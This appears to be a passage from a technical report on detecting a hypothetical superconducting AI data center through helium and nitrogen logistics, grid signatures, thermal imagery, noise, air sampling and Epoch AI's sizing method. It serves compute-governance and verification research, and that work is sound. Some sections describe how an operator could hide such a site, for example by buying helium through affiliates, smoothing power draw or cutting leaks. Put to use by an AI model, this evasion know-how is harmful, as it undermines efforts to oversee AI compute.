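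An operator could avoid placing a conspicuous helium order in several ways. A large technology company could order through an affiliate or contractor that already buys helium, such as a chip factory, for which an extra 10 tonnes would be a normal variation. It could also fill the plant slowly, or buy the helium years ahead and store it as compressed gas, which does not boil off. One to eight gas tanks of the size CERN uses would hold a medium site's entire fill.

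Helium purchases are easier to trace in some countries than in others. The United States sold 81 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, consumed 51 million and exported far more than it imported, so a site there could buy domestic helium that never crossed a border. China produced only about 500 tonnes in 2025, and its factories rely heavily on imports, which leave customs records. Its export ban mainly keeps helium available for domestic users and takes little away from other countries. US figures for 2021 to 2024 imply that the United States bought only about 70 tonnes a year from China. China's 2025 production would fill the large case at least 20 times over, so a state-backed site there could use domestic gas without appearing in any foreign company's order book.

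The shortage therefore helps investigators who can question gas suppliers but does little for those who rely on public data. It may also ease before anyone fills a full-scale superconducting system, since such systems are still years away. Algérie360 describes new helium production in the United States, Canada and South Africa, and the market had a surplus as recently as 2025.

### Liquid nitrogen for precooling

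Nitrogen makes up 78 percent of the air, so nobody has to ship it across oceans, and hospitals, food companies and steelworks buy it routinely. Buying liquid nitrogen is therefore not unusual, but a cryogenic facility can need enough of it for the delivery trucks to be a visible sign of the facility.

Newly purchased helium takes the most liquid nitrogen to liquefy because no cold gas returns from the load to precool it. It needs about 3 grams of nitrogen per gram of helium, according to slides from Jefferson Lab, a US accelerator laboratory. Liquefying a first fill of 6 tonnes would take about 18 tonnes of nitrogen, or one truckload, which is trivial for a computer site.

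Precooling large equipment takes far more liquid nitrogen. For the LHC's 37,000 tonnes of hardware, CERN expected to need 10,000 tonnes, or a truckload every hour for two weeks, according to Johnston. A computer has much less mass to cool. If each stack and its vessel together weighed a tonne, even the large case would need no more than about 50 tonnes at the same ratio, or three truckloads.

Plants that use nitrogen continuously, as LCLS-II does, need fewer turbines and can compensate for imperfect heat exchangers at the warm end. LCLS-II's six-day nitrogen supply weighs about 130 tonnes, so the plant uses around 21 tonnes a day, roughly one truckload. A medium site built the same way would receive a nitrogen truck nearly every day and a helium delivery perhaps once a year. A site that used nitrogen only for cooldown, like the LHC, would not need these regular nitrogen deliveries.

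### Liquid nitrogen for memory at 77 K

The memory could use more nitrogen than any of this. In *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute* (2025), Joshi, a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, calculates how much liquid nitrogen must boil to cool a data center of conventional chips. The same physics applies to any load at 77 K.

Joshi starts with a 5-megawatt conventional data center and assumes that chips at 77 K do 45 times as much computing per watt of electricity. The same work then takes 111 kilowatts. Over a year, 111 kilowatts adds up to 3.5 × 10¹² joules of heat. Each kilogram of liquid nitrogen absorbs 2 × 10⁵ joules when it boils, so the site uses

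3.5 × 10¹² J ÷ 2 × 10⁵ J/kg ≈ 17.5 million kilograms a year,

which Joshi rounds to 18 million. At 20 tonnes a truck, that is nearly 900 deliveries a year, or between two and three a day. Joshi assumes a price of 25 cents a kilogram, so the nitrogen costs $4.4 million a year. The original 5-megawatt data center would pay the same $4.4 million for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the entire saving from the more efficient chips goes to the nitrogen supplier.

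Joshi's arithmetic is right, but his result is more likely to be too low than too high because, as he notes on his slide, it leaves out heat that leaks in from the surroundings. He also leaves out the cooling available from the nitrogen vapor, which would lower the result. The vapor leaves at 77 K and can absorb about as much heat while warming to room temperature as it did in boiling. However, it could cool only things such as incoming cables and shields, because the chips would have to be warmer than 77 K to use it.

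imec's design produces a similar load in a single machine. The upper estimate of the memory heat for one 20-exaFLOPS stack is about 100 kilowatts, which would boil off about 43 tonnes of nitrogen a day, or two truckloads. The small case, which might need less than a tonne of helium for its whole life apart from top-ups, could therefore have more than 700 nitrogen deliveries a year. At the same upper estimate, the medium case would need 40 to 100 trucks a day. Even if the true memory heat were ten times lower, that would still mean 4 to 10 trucks a day, which neighbors would certainly notice.

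### Liquefying nitrogen on site

Cost alone would probably be enough reason for an operator to avoid these deliveries. A nitrogen refrigerator that uses about 10 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed would need 1.1 megawatts for Joshi's load. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $1 million a year, compared with $4.4 million for delivered nitrogen. A refrigerator a third as efficient would still be cheaper to run, although the operator would have to buy it first.

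ITER's cryogenic plant has 1,300 kilowatts of nitrogen refrigeration. Replacing that with purchased liquid nitrogen would take about 560 tonnes, or 28 truckloads, a day. Because the plant's refrigerators turn the vapor back into liquid, it needed only a first load of 400,000 liters, about 320 tonnes or 16 truckloads. An air separation unit on the site is to replace losses with nitrogen extracted from the air, so top-ups need no deliveries.

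The choice between trucks and refrigerators also determines where the electricity use appears. If a site buys its nitrogen, the supplier uses the electricity for liquefaction, so the site's own grid connection looks smaller than its cooling would suggest. For a load of Joshi's size, a refrigerator would replace nearly 900 truck visits a year but add about 1 megawatt of demand and increase the site's waste heat. The operator of a small site on an industrial estate might find the trucks easier to explain, particularly if neighboring sites receive gas deliveries too. At the medium or large scale, on-site refrigeration is the only practical option unless the memory gives off far less heat than the upper estimate.

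## Electricity use, waste heat, noise and leaked helium

An operator can keep liquid helium indoors and spread gas orders over months, but a running refrigerator still draws power, gives off heat, makes noise and leaks a little helium. Outsiders can measure all of these with instruments ranging from a substation meter to a satellite. Most of the readings would show that a large machine was running but not what it cooled.

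### Steady motors and swinging GPUs

A helium refrigerator's electrical load comes from large motors that run for months at a time. One of the LHC's 4.2-megawatt refrigerators has five compressors, so each motor draws a little over 0.8 megawatts on average. Claudet plots the power use of the LHC's whole cryogenic system from July 2009 to September 2011, labelling stops, plant tests, a cooldown and long physics runs. Running half the ring on fewer refrigerators saved a steady 8 megawatts. The plot is too coarse to show second-to-second changes, but a screw compressor is heavy and normally turns at a constant speed, and nothing in the helium cycle would make five of them slow down together every few seconds.

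GPUs training an AI model raise and lower their power use together. Each GPU computes on its own share of the data, then all of them pause to exchange results, which takes much less power (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100 draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle, so its demand on the grid changes by 667 watts once losses in the power supply are included. Measured swings recur at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds.

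A conventional 40-megawatt site would have nearly 29,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, so its demand could swing by about 19 megawatts. Larger drops are possible because, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a training site can fall from nearly full power toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds, and recover just as quickly.

Grid operators have recorded oscillations of this size. Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, reports two cases from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. In July 2024 a large customer's demand oscillated by about 40 megawatts, and that October ERCOT recorded an oscillation of about 50 megawatts at 23 cycles per second. Yazdanpanah doesn't say what kind of customers were involved, but data centers and cryptocurrency mines make up more than 90 percent of the large loads that ERCOT has approved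 or connected. CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025) also lists a "compute load oscillation event" at ERCOT and a data center oscillation at Dominion, a utility in Virginia. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that nobody has published measurements from the newest sites.

A grid operator's ability to tell a cryoplant from a GPU site depends on how often its instruments take readings. The two look alike in hourly data, because a training run keeps its GPUs near full power for days or months. Readings every few seconds would show the slower swings in GPU power. Following swings of up to 3 per second takes more than six readings a second. ERCOT recorded the 23-per-second oscillation with a fault recorder that takes 1,200 samples a second, or 20 per cycle of the alternating current. Such recorders are usually at the customer's connection point,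 and their data stay with the utility and the grid operator. Training swings can also excite slow oscillations between distant parts of a grid, so a remote sensor might register them, but it could not easily locate the source.

A superconducting computer training AI models would also alternate between computing and exchanging data, but its refrigerator would smooth out much of the resulting change in power demand. If a 1-kilowatt stack paused for ten seconds in a bath of 60 kilograms of liquid helium, about half a kilogram less helium would boil off, and the compressors' power would barely change. The memory and room-temperature electronics have no such buffer. If they used half the electricity of a 40-megawatt site and their power varied as much as that of GPUs, the site's demand would still vary by about 10 megawatts.

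A steady load is also becoming weaker evidence that a site doesn't use GPUs. NVIDIA describes controls on its GB200 systems that limit how fast power can rise and keep it above a set minimum. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes hardware that smooths the power of each rack, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to grid-connection rules that would limit oscillations. GPU sites that run trained models already have smaller power swings than sites that train them, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). Strong swings suggest conventional AI training, while a flat load could come from a cryoplant, a bitcoin mine, a gas works or a GPU site that smooths its power use.

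A site's response to a brief drop in grid voltage may be more revealing. Data centers protect their computers by switching to batteries, and Power Magazine explains that operators copied the same settings from campus to campus, so many sites disconnect at once. In July 2024, about 1.5 gigawatts of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). An operator would be less likely to put megawatt-sized compressor motors on batteries. The motors would either keep running through the dip or stop, and a stopped cryoplant recovers slowly. Where one LHC refrigerator cools two sectors, Claudet gives a recovery time of just under 24 hours after a power failure. If a site returned to full load within minutes but its computers took most of a day to restart, that would be a useful clue that it has a cryoplant, but the utility's meter would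 show only the return to full load.

New rules may give regulators in North America more data. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid there, plans to register owners of computing loads above 20 megawatts, according to Energy Central's *NERC just put data centers on notice*. The large reference case exceeds that threshold, unlike the medium case. But most of the large site's power would go to compressors, so whether its owner had to register might depend on whether NERC counted the whole site or only the electronics. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) reports that a standards project begun in March 2026 is still considering the term "computational load".

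### What a thermal satellite can see

When a refrigerator uses 500 watts of electricity to remove each watt of heat from the chips, the chips supply 0.2 percent of the heat it releases and the electricity supplies the rest. A 40-megawatt cryogenic site therefore warms its surroundings as much as any other 40-megawatt site.

A cryoplant's cooling water can be somewhat cooler than a GPU site's. Water carries up to 3.5 megawatts of heat away from each LHC compressor station, including up to 3 megawatts from the compressors' oil. Claudet's diagram shows this water staying between about 20 and 30 °C. Outdoor air may be hotter than that in warm weather, so operators normally use cooling towers, which evaporate part of the water. GPU racks that accept water at 45 °C can more often use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator. If evaporation removed 80 percent of the heat from a 40-megawatt cryoplant,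 the towers would evaporate about 13 liters of water a second, or more than 1,100 tonnes a day. Much of the heat would leave as water vapor, so the site might look cooler to a thermal camera than a GPU site of the same power.

The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims a resolution of 3.5 meters in scenes of 16 square kilometers, and says the images show which chillers and substations are under load. At that resolution, the medium case's cooling-tower building would fill about 28 pixels and the large case's about 110. Landsat, the American public satellite program, has thermal pixels about 100 meters wide, so the large case's entire cryoplant would fill one or two pixels.

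SatVu demonstrated satellite thermal imaging on a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image was probably old, although *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company called it a near-real-time view. SatVu released it in January 2026, when its only satellite so far had worked for six months in 2023, according to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026). A second satellite, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, and became operational on June 29, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. It has since shown activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced it. These images are good evidence that thermal imaging can show whether a plant is running, although the examples come from the company.

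Clouds absorb infrared from the ground and emit their own, so a thermal satellite measures the cloud top when the sky is overcast (Alfouly, 2026, *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature Gap-Free*), although SatVu says its monitoring works "regardless of weather". Under clear skies, satellites measure the radiative temperature of the surfaces they can see (*Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard*, 2025), not the warm air that leaves a cooling system. A thermal camera can detect a warm roof, but infrared does not pass through it, so The National's headline about seeing inside buildings is misleading.

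Estimating power from surface temperature is harder still. A surface near 27 °C radiates about 6 watts more per square meter for each degree of warming. If the large case's 1,400 square meters of cooling towers were 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings, they would radiate an extra 86 kilowatts, or about 0.2 percent of the site's 40 megawatts. Moving air and vapor carry away nearly all the rest. To calculate the total from a thermal image, an analyst would have to estimate the airflow and the share of heat removed by evaporation, and an error in either estimate would affect the result far more than the camera's imprecision.

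Cryogenic equipment does not look especially cold from above, because the outer walls of vacuum-insulated liquid helium tanks and well-made cold boxes stay close to air temperature. The finned vaporizers beside a liquid nitrogen tank are an exception because they frost over when the site draws gas, but they may be only a pixel or two wide.

Facilities can also pipe their waste heat elsewhere instead of releasing it on site. Cryogenics staff at the European Spallation Source, a neutron laboratory in Lund, Sweden, told Physics World that it plans to send at least half its waste heat to the city's heating system and already recovers heat from its helium compressors' oil coolers, gas coolers and motors. If a computing site did the same, thermal images would understate its power use, but the pipes and the contract with the heating company would be additional evidence.

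### The sound of screw compressors

Screw compressors are loud enough that CERN soundproofs their halls, but published measurements of the noise outside a large helium plant are scarce. Full acoustic tests of large data center cooling equipment are also rare, according to ECD Online's *Tackling aircon noise in data centres*. The pitch of a screw compressor can be calculated because gas leaves it in pulses, one for each lobe of the driving rotor on each turn. A common design has four or five lobes and turns nearly 50 times a second in Europe or 60 in the United States, which produces a tone of about 200 to 300 hertz and fainter tones at multiples of that frequency.

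Conventional data centers make tones in the same range. Many chillers contain smaller screw compressors, and a 16-cylinder diesel generator running at 1,500 or 1,800 revolutions a minute fires 200 or 240 times a second. The timing of the noise is more useful for identifying helium compressors, because they run at much the same load all year, whereas generators usually run only for tests and power cuts, and chillers work harder on hot days. CERN's acoustic service offers continuous, unattended monitoring at site boundaries and compares the results with machine operations. An outside observer with a good microphone could make the same recording but would have to guess what the machines were doing.

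Compressor noise carries only a short distance. If a compressor building emitted a sound power of 100 decibels (0.01 watts), the level over open ground would be about 44 decibels at 250 meters and 32 at 1 kilometer, which is close to the background on a quiet rural night. In a town, traffic would mask it at a much shorter distance. The cooling tower fans are outdoors and would probably be louder than the compressors, but they sound like those of any other cooling tower.

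Soundproofing would not look suspicious. HSE's *Enclosing ammonia compressors in seafood freezing*, a case study by Britain's safety regulator, describes a fish processor that had to enclose four 250-kilowatt compressors because they stood where people worked. For the packaged coolers at a small site, Bluefors' *Sound Isolation* advertises boxes that quiet the motor for people working beside it, and the building's walls would muffle the remaining noise.

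Vibration might reveal more than sound. The usual type of electric motor runs slightly slower than the grid frequency would dictate, by an amount that depends on its load. Several compressors would therefore shake the ground at slightly different frequencies, and a sensitive seismometer near the fence could in principle separate and count them. Multiplying the count by about 0.8 megawatts per compressor would give a rough estimate of the plant's size. Separate concrete pads like ITER's would weaken the signal, and nobody seems to have published such a count at a helium plant.

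### Leaked helium in the air

Satellites can map methane and carbon dioxide leaks because those gases absorb infrared light at particular wavelengths. Helium consists of single atoms with no chemical bonds to vibrate, so it absorbs no infrared and satellites cannot detect helium leaks that way. An investigator has to collect air near the site and measure how much helium it contains.

Air naturally contains 5.24 parts per million (ppm) of helium. Scripps Oceanography notes that helium is fairly easy to detect in air, but small changes are hard to measure. *Short-term variability of atmospheric helium revealed through a cryo-enrichment method* (Birner, Morgan and Keeling, 2023) describes the best published method for nearly continuous measurements. Air flows through a thin steel tube at 33 to 34 K, where most of the nitrogen and oxygen freezes onto the walls, raising the ratio of helium to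 nitrogen in the remaining gas at least a thousandfold. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, then switches between this sample and a reference gas every ten seconds. After ten minutes, the method can measure a change of 0.0022 percent of the natural 5.24 ppm, which geochemists write as 22 "per meg".

Suppose a site holds 10 tonnes of helium and loses 10 percent of it a year. A tonne a year is 0.032 grams a second, about as much as the steady leak of one LHC refrigerator. The standard formula for a plume from a ground-level source gives the concentration C along its center line:

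C = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

Here Q is the leak rate, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure the plume's sideways and vertical spread. Under an overcast sky, σy and σz are about 76 and 38 meters at a distance of 1 kilometer. With a wind of 2 meters a second, the concentration C is 1.7 millionths of a gram per cubic meter. Helium weighs about 166 grams per cubic meter, so the leak adds 0.0105 parts per million. This is 0.2 percent of the natural level, or 2,000 per meg, which is about 90 times the instrument's precision.

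The weather changes the answer a great deal, because sunshine stirs the air and a clear night leaves it still. For the same leak and the same wind, the increases in per meg would be:

| Distance downwind | Sunny afternoon | Overcast | Clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 320 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 km | 80 | 660 | 4,000 |
| 5 km | 15 | 170 | 1,100 |

Variation in the helium content of ordinary air limits detection more than the instrument's precision does. Birner and colleagues sampled air from a pier near San Diego for five weeks in 2022 and found a daily cycle of 450 to 500 per meg, with changes of up to 1,500 per meg from one hour to the next. The largest variations came at night and in the early morning, when the plume would also be strongest. Most of the extra helium came from natural gas, which contains a little helium, and rose and fell with the carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

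An investigator can use that link by measuring carbon dioxide at the same time and subtracting the helium that should come with it. At the pier, the remainder exceeded 500 per meg in only a few episodes. If 500 per meg is taken as a practical limit for a single instrument, the example leak would stand out at 1 kilometer under an overcast sky and only barely at 2. Comparison with a second sample taken upwind at the same time would remove much of the regional variation and extend the range, perhaps to 5 kilometers. The sampler would still have to be in the plume, which is only a few hundred meters wide at 1 kilometer.

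Helium from burned natural gas could easily be mistaken for a leak from a cryogenic facility. Birner and colleagues estimate that San Diego's gas contains about 0.13 percent helium. At that concentration, a gas turbine generating 2 megawatts would release as much helium as the example site, and many data centers now have far larger turbines. But where the turbine's exhaust raised helium by 2,000 per meg, it would also raise carbon dioxide by around 8 parts per million. A rise in helium without a rise in carbon dioxide or methane would point to stored helium, but it wouldn't show who was storing it.

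For the reference cases, the helium signal scales with the yearly helium top-up. Under an overcast sky, 1 kilometer away, the small site would add at most about 200 per meg, too little to distinguish from the background. The medium site would add between 200 and 5,400 per meg, and the large one between 600 and 22,000. The upper figures are easy to measure but the lower ones are not, so failing to detect helium would be only weak evidence that a site had no cryoplant.

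New plants leak more helium than older ones. The European Spallation Source expects to replace about half its helium every year for the first five years, then less than a quarter a year. An accidental release would be easier to detect than routine leakage. Losing a tonne in one hour would be nearly 9,000 times the example rate. Although that much light gas would tend to rise, an instrument tens of kilometers away might detect it if it were running and downwind.

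An investigator could fill flasks with air on public roads upwind and downwind of a site and send them to a laboratory, without bringing a mass spectrometer to the site. The method of Birner and colleagues uses only about 300 milliliters of air in ten minutes, and they suggest using it on air that others have collected in flasks. However, few laboratories can make the measurement this well.

The operator can reduce the leak and has a financial reason to do so. Refrigeration and Aircon reports that GEA, which made the helium compressors for FAIR, an accelerator under construction in Germany, fitted a second sealing ring to the low-pressure machines and tested them for leaks with helium. This was meant to save the customer money, but the same measures would move a medium site toward the low end of its range of leak rates, where the plume would be indistinguishable from the city's other helium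 emissions.

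## Comparison with a conventional AI data center

Analysts who track AI data centers count the cooling equipment in satellite images, check the count against permits and company statements, and use it to estimate electricity use and then computing capacity. They rarely record noise or sample the air. The capacity estimate works at conventional sites because their chips do a roughly known amount of computing per watt. At a superconducting site, the same method would greatly underestimate capacity.

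### How Epoch AI sizes a site

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes detailed estimates for 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and then look for it in images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

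The combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation sets a modern AI data center apart from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units also show how large the site is. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number of its fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Two formulas then give the site's power:

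IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

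Permits can be used to check capacity estimates. US data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and individual capacity. Some permits also cover cooling towers. For seven towers at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, while a permit document listed a water flow that corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

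That is good evidence that a tower's capacity can be judged from its fans, but the heat it removes can differ from its capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the site's buildings at only 79 megawatts of IT power. The seven towers may have a lot of spare capacity, or they may serve more than one building.

Epoch AI's model gave results between 77 and 118 percent of the other estimates available for comparison. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same data. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause larger errors. Their cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the units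 were air-cooled condensers.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good model for a gigawatt-scale conventional data center. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes eight buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each. Six estimates of total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. Epoch AI settled on 147, so the site would use nearly 1.2 gigawatts at its peak. The images were less reliable for dating the start of operations. Two more buildings, 3 and 4, looked finished on March 24, 2026, but four weeks later Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 megawatts were running, about what the first two buildings use. Epoch AI therefore estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 opened in late May.

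The last step converts IT power into computing capacity. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a site contains, so it infers them from the owner's chip purchases and the building's opening date. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Abilene has about 1.02 million, or 1,240 per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates only 81,000 for 170 megawatts at a site in Inner Mongolia, or fewer than 480 per megawatt, because it assumes the site uses Huawei's own chips. Computing capacity per megawatt therefore varies by a factor of 2.6 even between conventional sites.

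### Checking company claims at Ajman and Colossus

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, uses two case studies to examine how well images can check public claims about a site. The author had worked on Epoch AI's directory, so the studies are not a fully independent test of the directory's method.

One study follows a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, is building in Ajman. On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed ground. In April 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June show builders still laying what are probably concrete slabs. What looks like the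 metal frame was not close to complete until August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

In October 2024, Khazna expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. The images fit the later date much better.

The other study looks at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI received permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from a dedicated flight in spring 2025 show 35. The Federation of American Scientists considers this a clear violation of the permit. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

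The study also estimates the site's electricity supply. The local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image, an existing one of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. A third looks about as large as the planned one, so the author inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts. The utility had announced the same amount in May 2025, five months before the image used in the study, so the agreement is a weak test of the method. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was 200 to 500 megawatts, a wide range that includes the published 300.

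In both cases, the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers, partly because the buildings can look generic. Images are most useful for checking claims about a known site, especially during construction, when the foundations may show how the builders plan to arrange the racks. Similarly, if a cryoplant's compressors stood on separate concrete pads, as ITER's do, an analyst might be able to count the pads before the roof covered them.

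### Applying the method to the reference cases

An analyst would be unlikely to start looking at any of the three reference sites. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI says its search can miss sites below 100 megawatts. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its directory covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 78 percent. Even the large reference case, at 40 megawatts, would be smaller than most sites in the directory. A company that sold superconducting computing would probably announce its first site, but a site would be harder to detect if its operator wanted to keep it secret.

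An image of the large site would show the three features that Epoch AI looks for, but in an unusual arrangement. Nearly all the heat would come from the compressors, so the cooling towers would stand beside the compressor hall, and the computer hall might have almost no coolers. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that two of three zones had enough cooling for AI and the third did not. An analyst applying the same test would probably mistake the superconducting computer hall for a warehouse or an ordinary server building, and the compressor hall for a factory.

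A cryoplant's cooling towers could show the usual signs that a site is operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for colored streaks on the fans and water vapor above the towers. The streaks appear because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, and a turning fan moves in between. An analyst could not tell from either sign what the towers were cooling.

The number of backup generators is harder to predict. Conventional data centers often have enough to run the whole site, though the largest AI sites increasingly don't. The operator of a cryoplant could also back up the whole site, or only the electronics and the equipment that keeps helium from escaping. Partial backup would save money, but the refrigerators might need most of a day to recover after a power cut. The site's air-quality permit would also list few diesel engines.

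The table compares the reference cases with a conventional 1-gigawatt site scaled from Abilene and Omaha. It assumes that diesel generators are 2 to 3 megawatts each, a common size, and that they cover the whole site unless stated otherwise.

| Feature | Conventional, 1 GW | Small, 0.5 MW | Medium, 10 MW | Large, 40 MW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer halls | About seven buildings of Abilene's type | One room | Perhaps one hall, for 20–45 stacks | One or a few halls, for 80–180 stacks | Shrinks |
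| Substation | One or more large outdoor yards | Ordinary building supply | Small yard, or an existing substation | Yard with one or two transformers of about 40 MVA | Stays, but smaller |
| Backup generators | About 330–500, often fewer | One | 4–5, or fewer | 14–20, or fewer | Shrinks |
| Outdoor coolers | At least 33 towers of Omaha's type, or many smaller chillers | One small unit | Cooling-tower building of about 340 m² | Cooling-tower buildings of about 1,400 m² | Stays, but smaller |
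| Compressor and cold-box halls | None | Machine room | 1,500–2,600 m² | 6,200–10,600 m² | New |
| Helium gas tanks | None | One of about 10 m³ | 1–7 of 250 m³ | 4–26 of 250 m³ | New |
| Liquid nitrogen tanks | Normally none | One or two large tanks if the site buys nitrogen for its memory | A few, beside nitrogen refrigerators | A few, beside larger nitrogen refrigerators | New |
| Helium deliveries | None | Less than one container, then small top-ups | One or two containers, then up to one a year | One to six containers, then up to three a year | New |
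| Nitrogen deliveries | Normally none | Up to two trucks a day | Few, if the site liquefies its own | Few, if the site liquefies its own | New |

The figures for halls, towers and tanks are scaled from laboratory plants, and the stack counts assume that each stack gives off 1 kilowatt. No developer has published a floor plan for a superconducting data center. The computer halls could be larger than those in the table, because the site would still need data storage, network equipment and access for maintenance.

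The estimate for cooling towers is also uncertain. Each of the seven towers at Omaha can reject about 30 megawatts, so two could in principle serve the large case. CERN's cooling tower buildings are much larger for the same heat, partly because they contain pumps and partly because helium compressors use cooler water than many data centers do.

A superconducting facility would not need its own power plant of the kind built for large AI sites. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports from permit documents that Abilene's on-site gas turbines have an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. That is nine times the power the large case would use. The medium case could do without a new substation, and the existing 8-megawatt substation at Colossus could have supplied four fifths of the power it needs.

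Fiber-optic connections might not shrink, because a superconducting site that served as many users as a gigawatt data center would need similar capacity. A site used for AI training would need less external capacity. In either case the cables are underground, so an analyst would be more likely to learn of them from permits than from images.

### The sizing error

An analyst who mistook the large site for a conventional data center would estimate its computing capacity incorrectly using Epoch AI's formulas. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a total of 40 megawatts implies 28.6 megawatts of IT power. At Abilene's rate of 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is about 35,000 H100-equivalents.

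The large case, however, is defined as a site that does the same work as a conventional 1-gigawatt data center. The same formulas give 884,000 H100-equivalents for 1 gigawatt, so the analyst would credit the site with one twenty-fifth of its capacity. For the medium case, the estimate would be about 8,800, or one hundredth. In general, if superconducting hardware is G times more efficient at the site boundary, the analyst will estimate only 1/G of the site's computing capacity.

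Even a perfect power measurement would not remove the error, which comes from the assumption about which chips are installed. A thermal image would not correct it either, because it shows only heat. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) would not help an analyst who counted only the superconducting chips as IT equipment. It would be between 222 and 500, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 at a conventional site.

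The size of the error depends on the developers' claims and on the chips used for comparison. imec's *Superconducting computing* mentions an efficiency gain of up to 200 times. At that gain, a site could do the work of a one-gigawatt conventional data center with 5 megawatts, and the analyst would miss 99.5 percent of the computing. With the fivefold gain that Blackburn simulated for an array of arithmetic units, the site would need 200 megawatts, and the analyst would still detect one fifth of its computing.

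The small case can be compared with the system imec modeled. By Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, the 20-exaFLOPS stack in imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* equals about 20,200 H100s. An analyst who knew only that it drew 0.5 megawatts would estimate about 440 H100s, or one forty-sixth of that number. imec claims its hundredfold gain over older chips, so an estimate for a site built from this system would probably be off by less than a factor of 100.

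Better conventional chips would reduce the error further. Epoch AI expects Google to open a fifth building at Omaha in 2028 with the same 79 megawatts of IT power as the first, but with about 400,000 H100-equivalents instead of 40,000. An analyst who assumed chips that efficient would underestimate the computing capacity of imec's system by a factor of about ten.

Recognizing the cryoplant would improve the estimate of computing capacity more than measuring the power precisely. If all 40 megawatts went to 4 K refrigerators, they could remove 80 to 180 kilowatts of heat. At imec's projected 20 exaFLOPS per kilowatt, the site would have 1.6 to 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If the chips gave off ten times as much heat, as the higher published switching energy implies, it would have 160,000 to 360,000. These estimates vary widely, but even the lowest is more than four times the 35,000 that the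 analyst would get by assuming GPUs.

Spending could be another clue. Epoch AI estimates that a conventional site typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, mostly for servers and networks, so a 40-megawatt site would cost about $1.2 billion. Nobody has published a price for a superconducting AI system, but an operator buying the equivalent of a gigawatt of GPUs might spend much more than $1.2 billion. An announced investment of $10 billion in a 40-megawatt site would be hard to explain with conventional equipment.

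### Cryogenic equipment in conventional data centers

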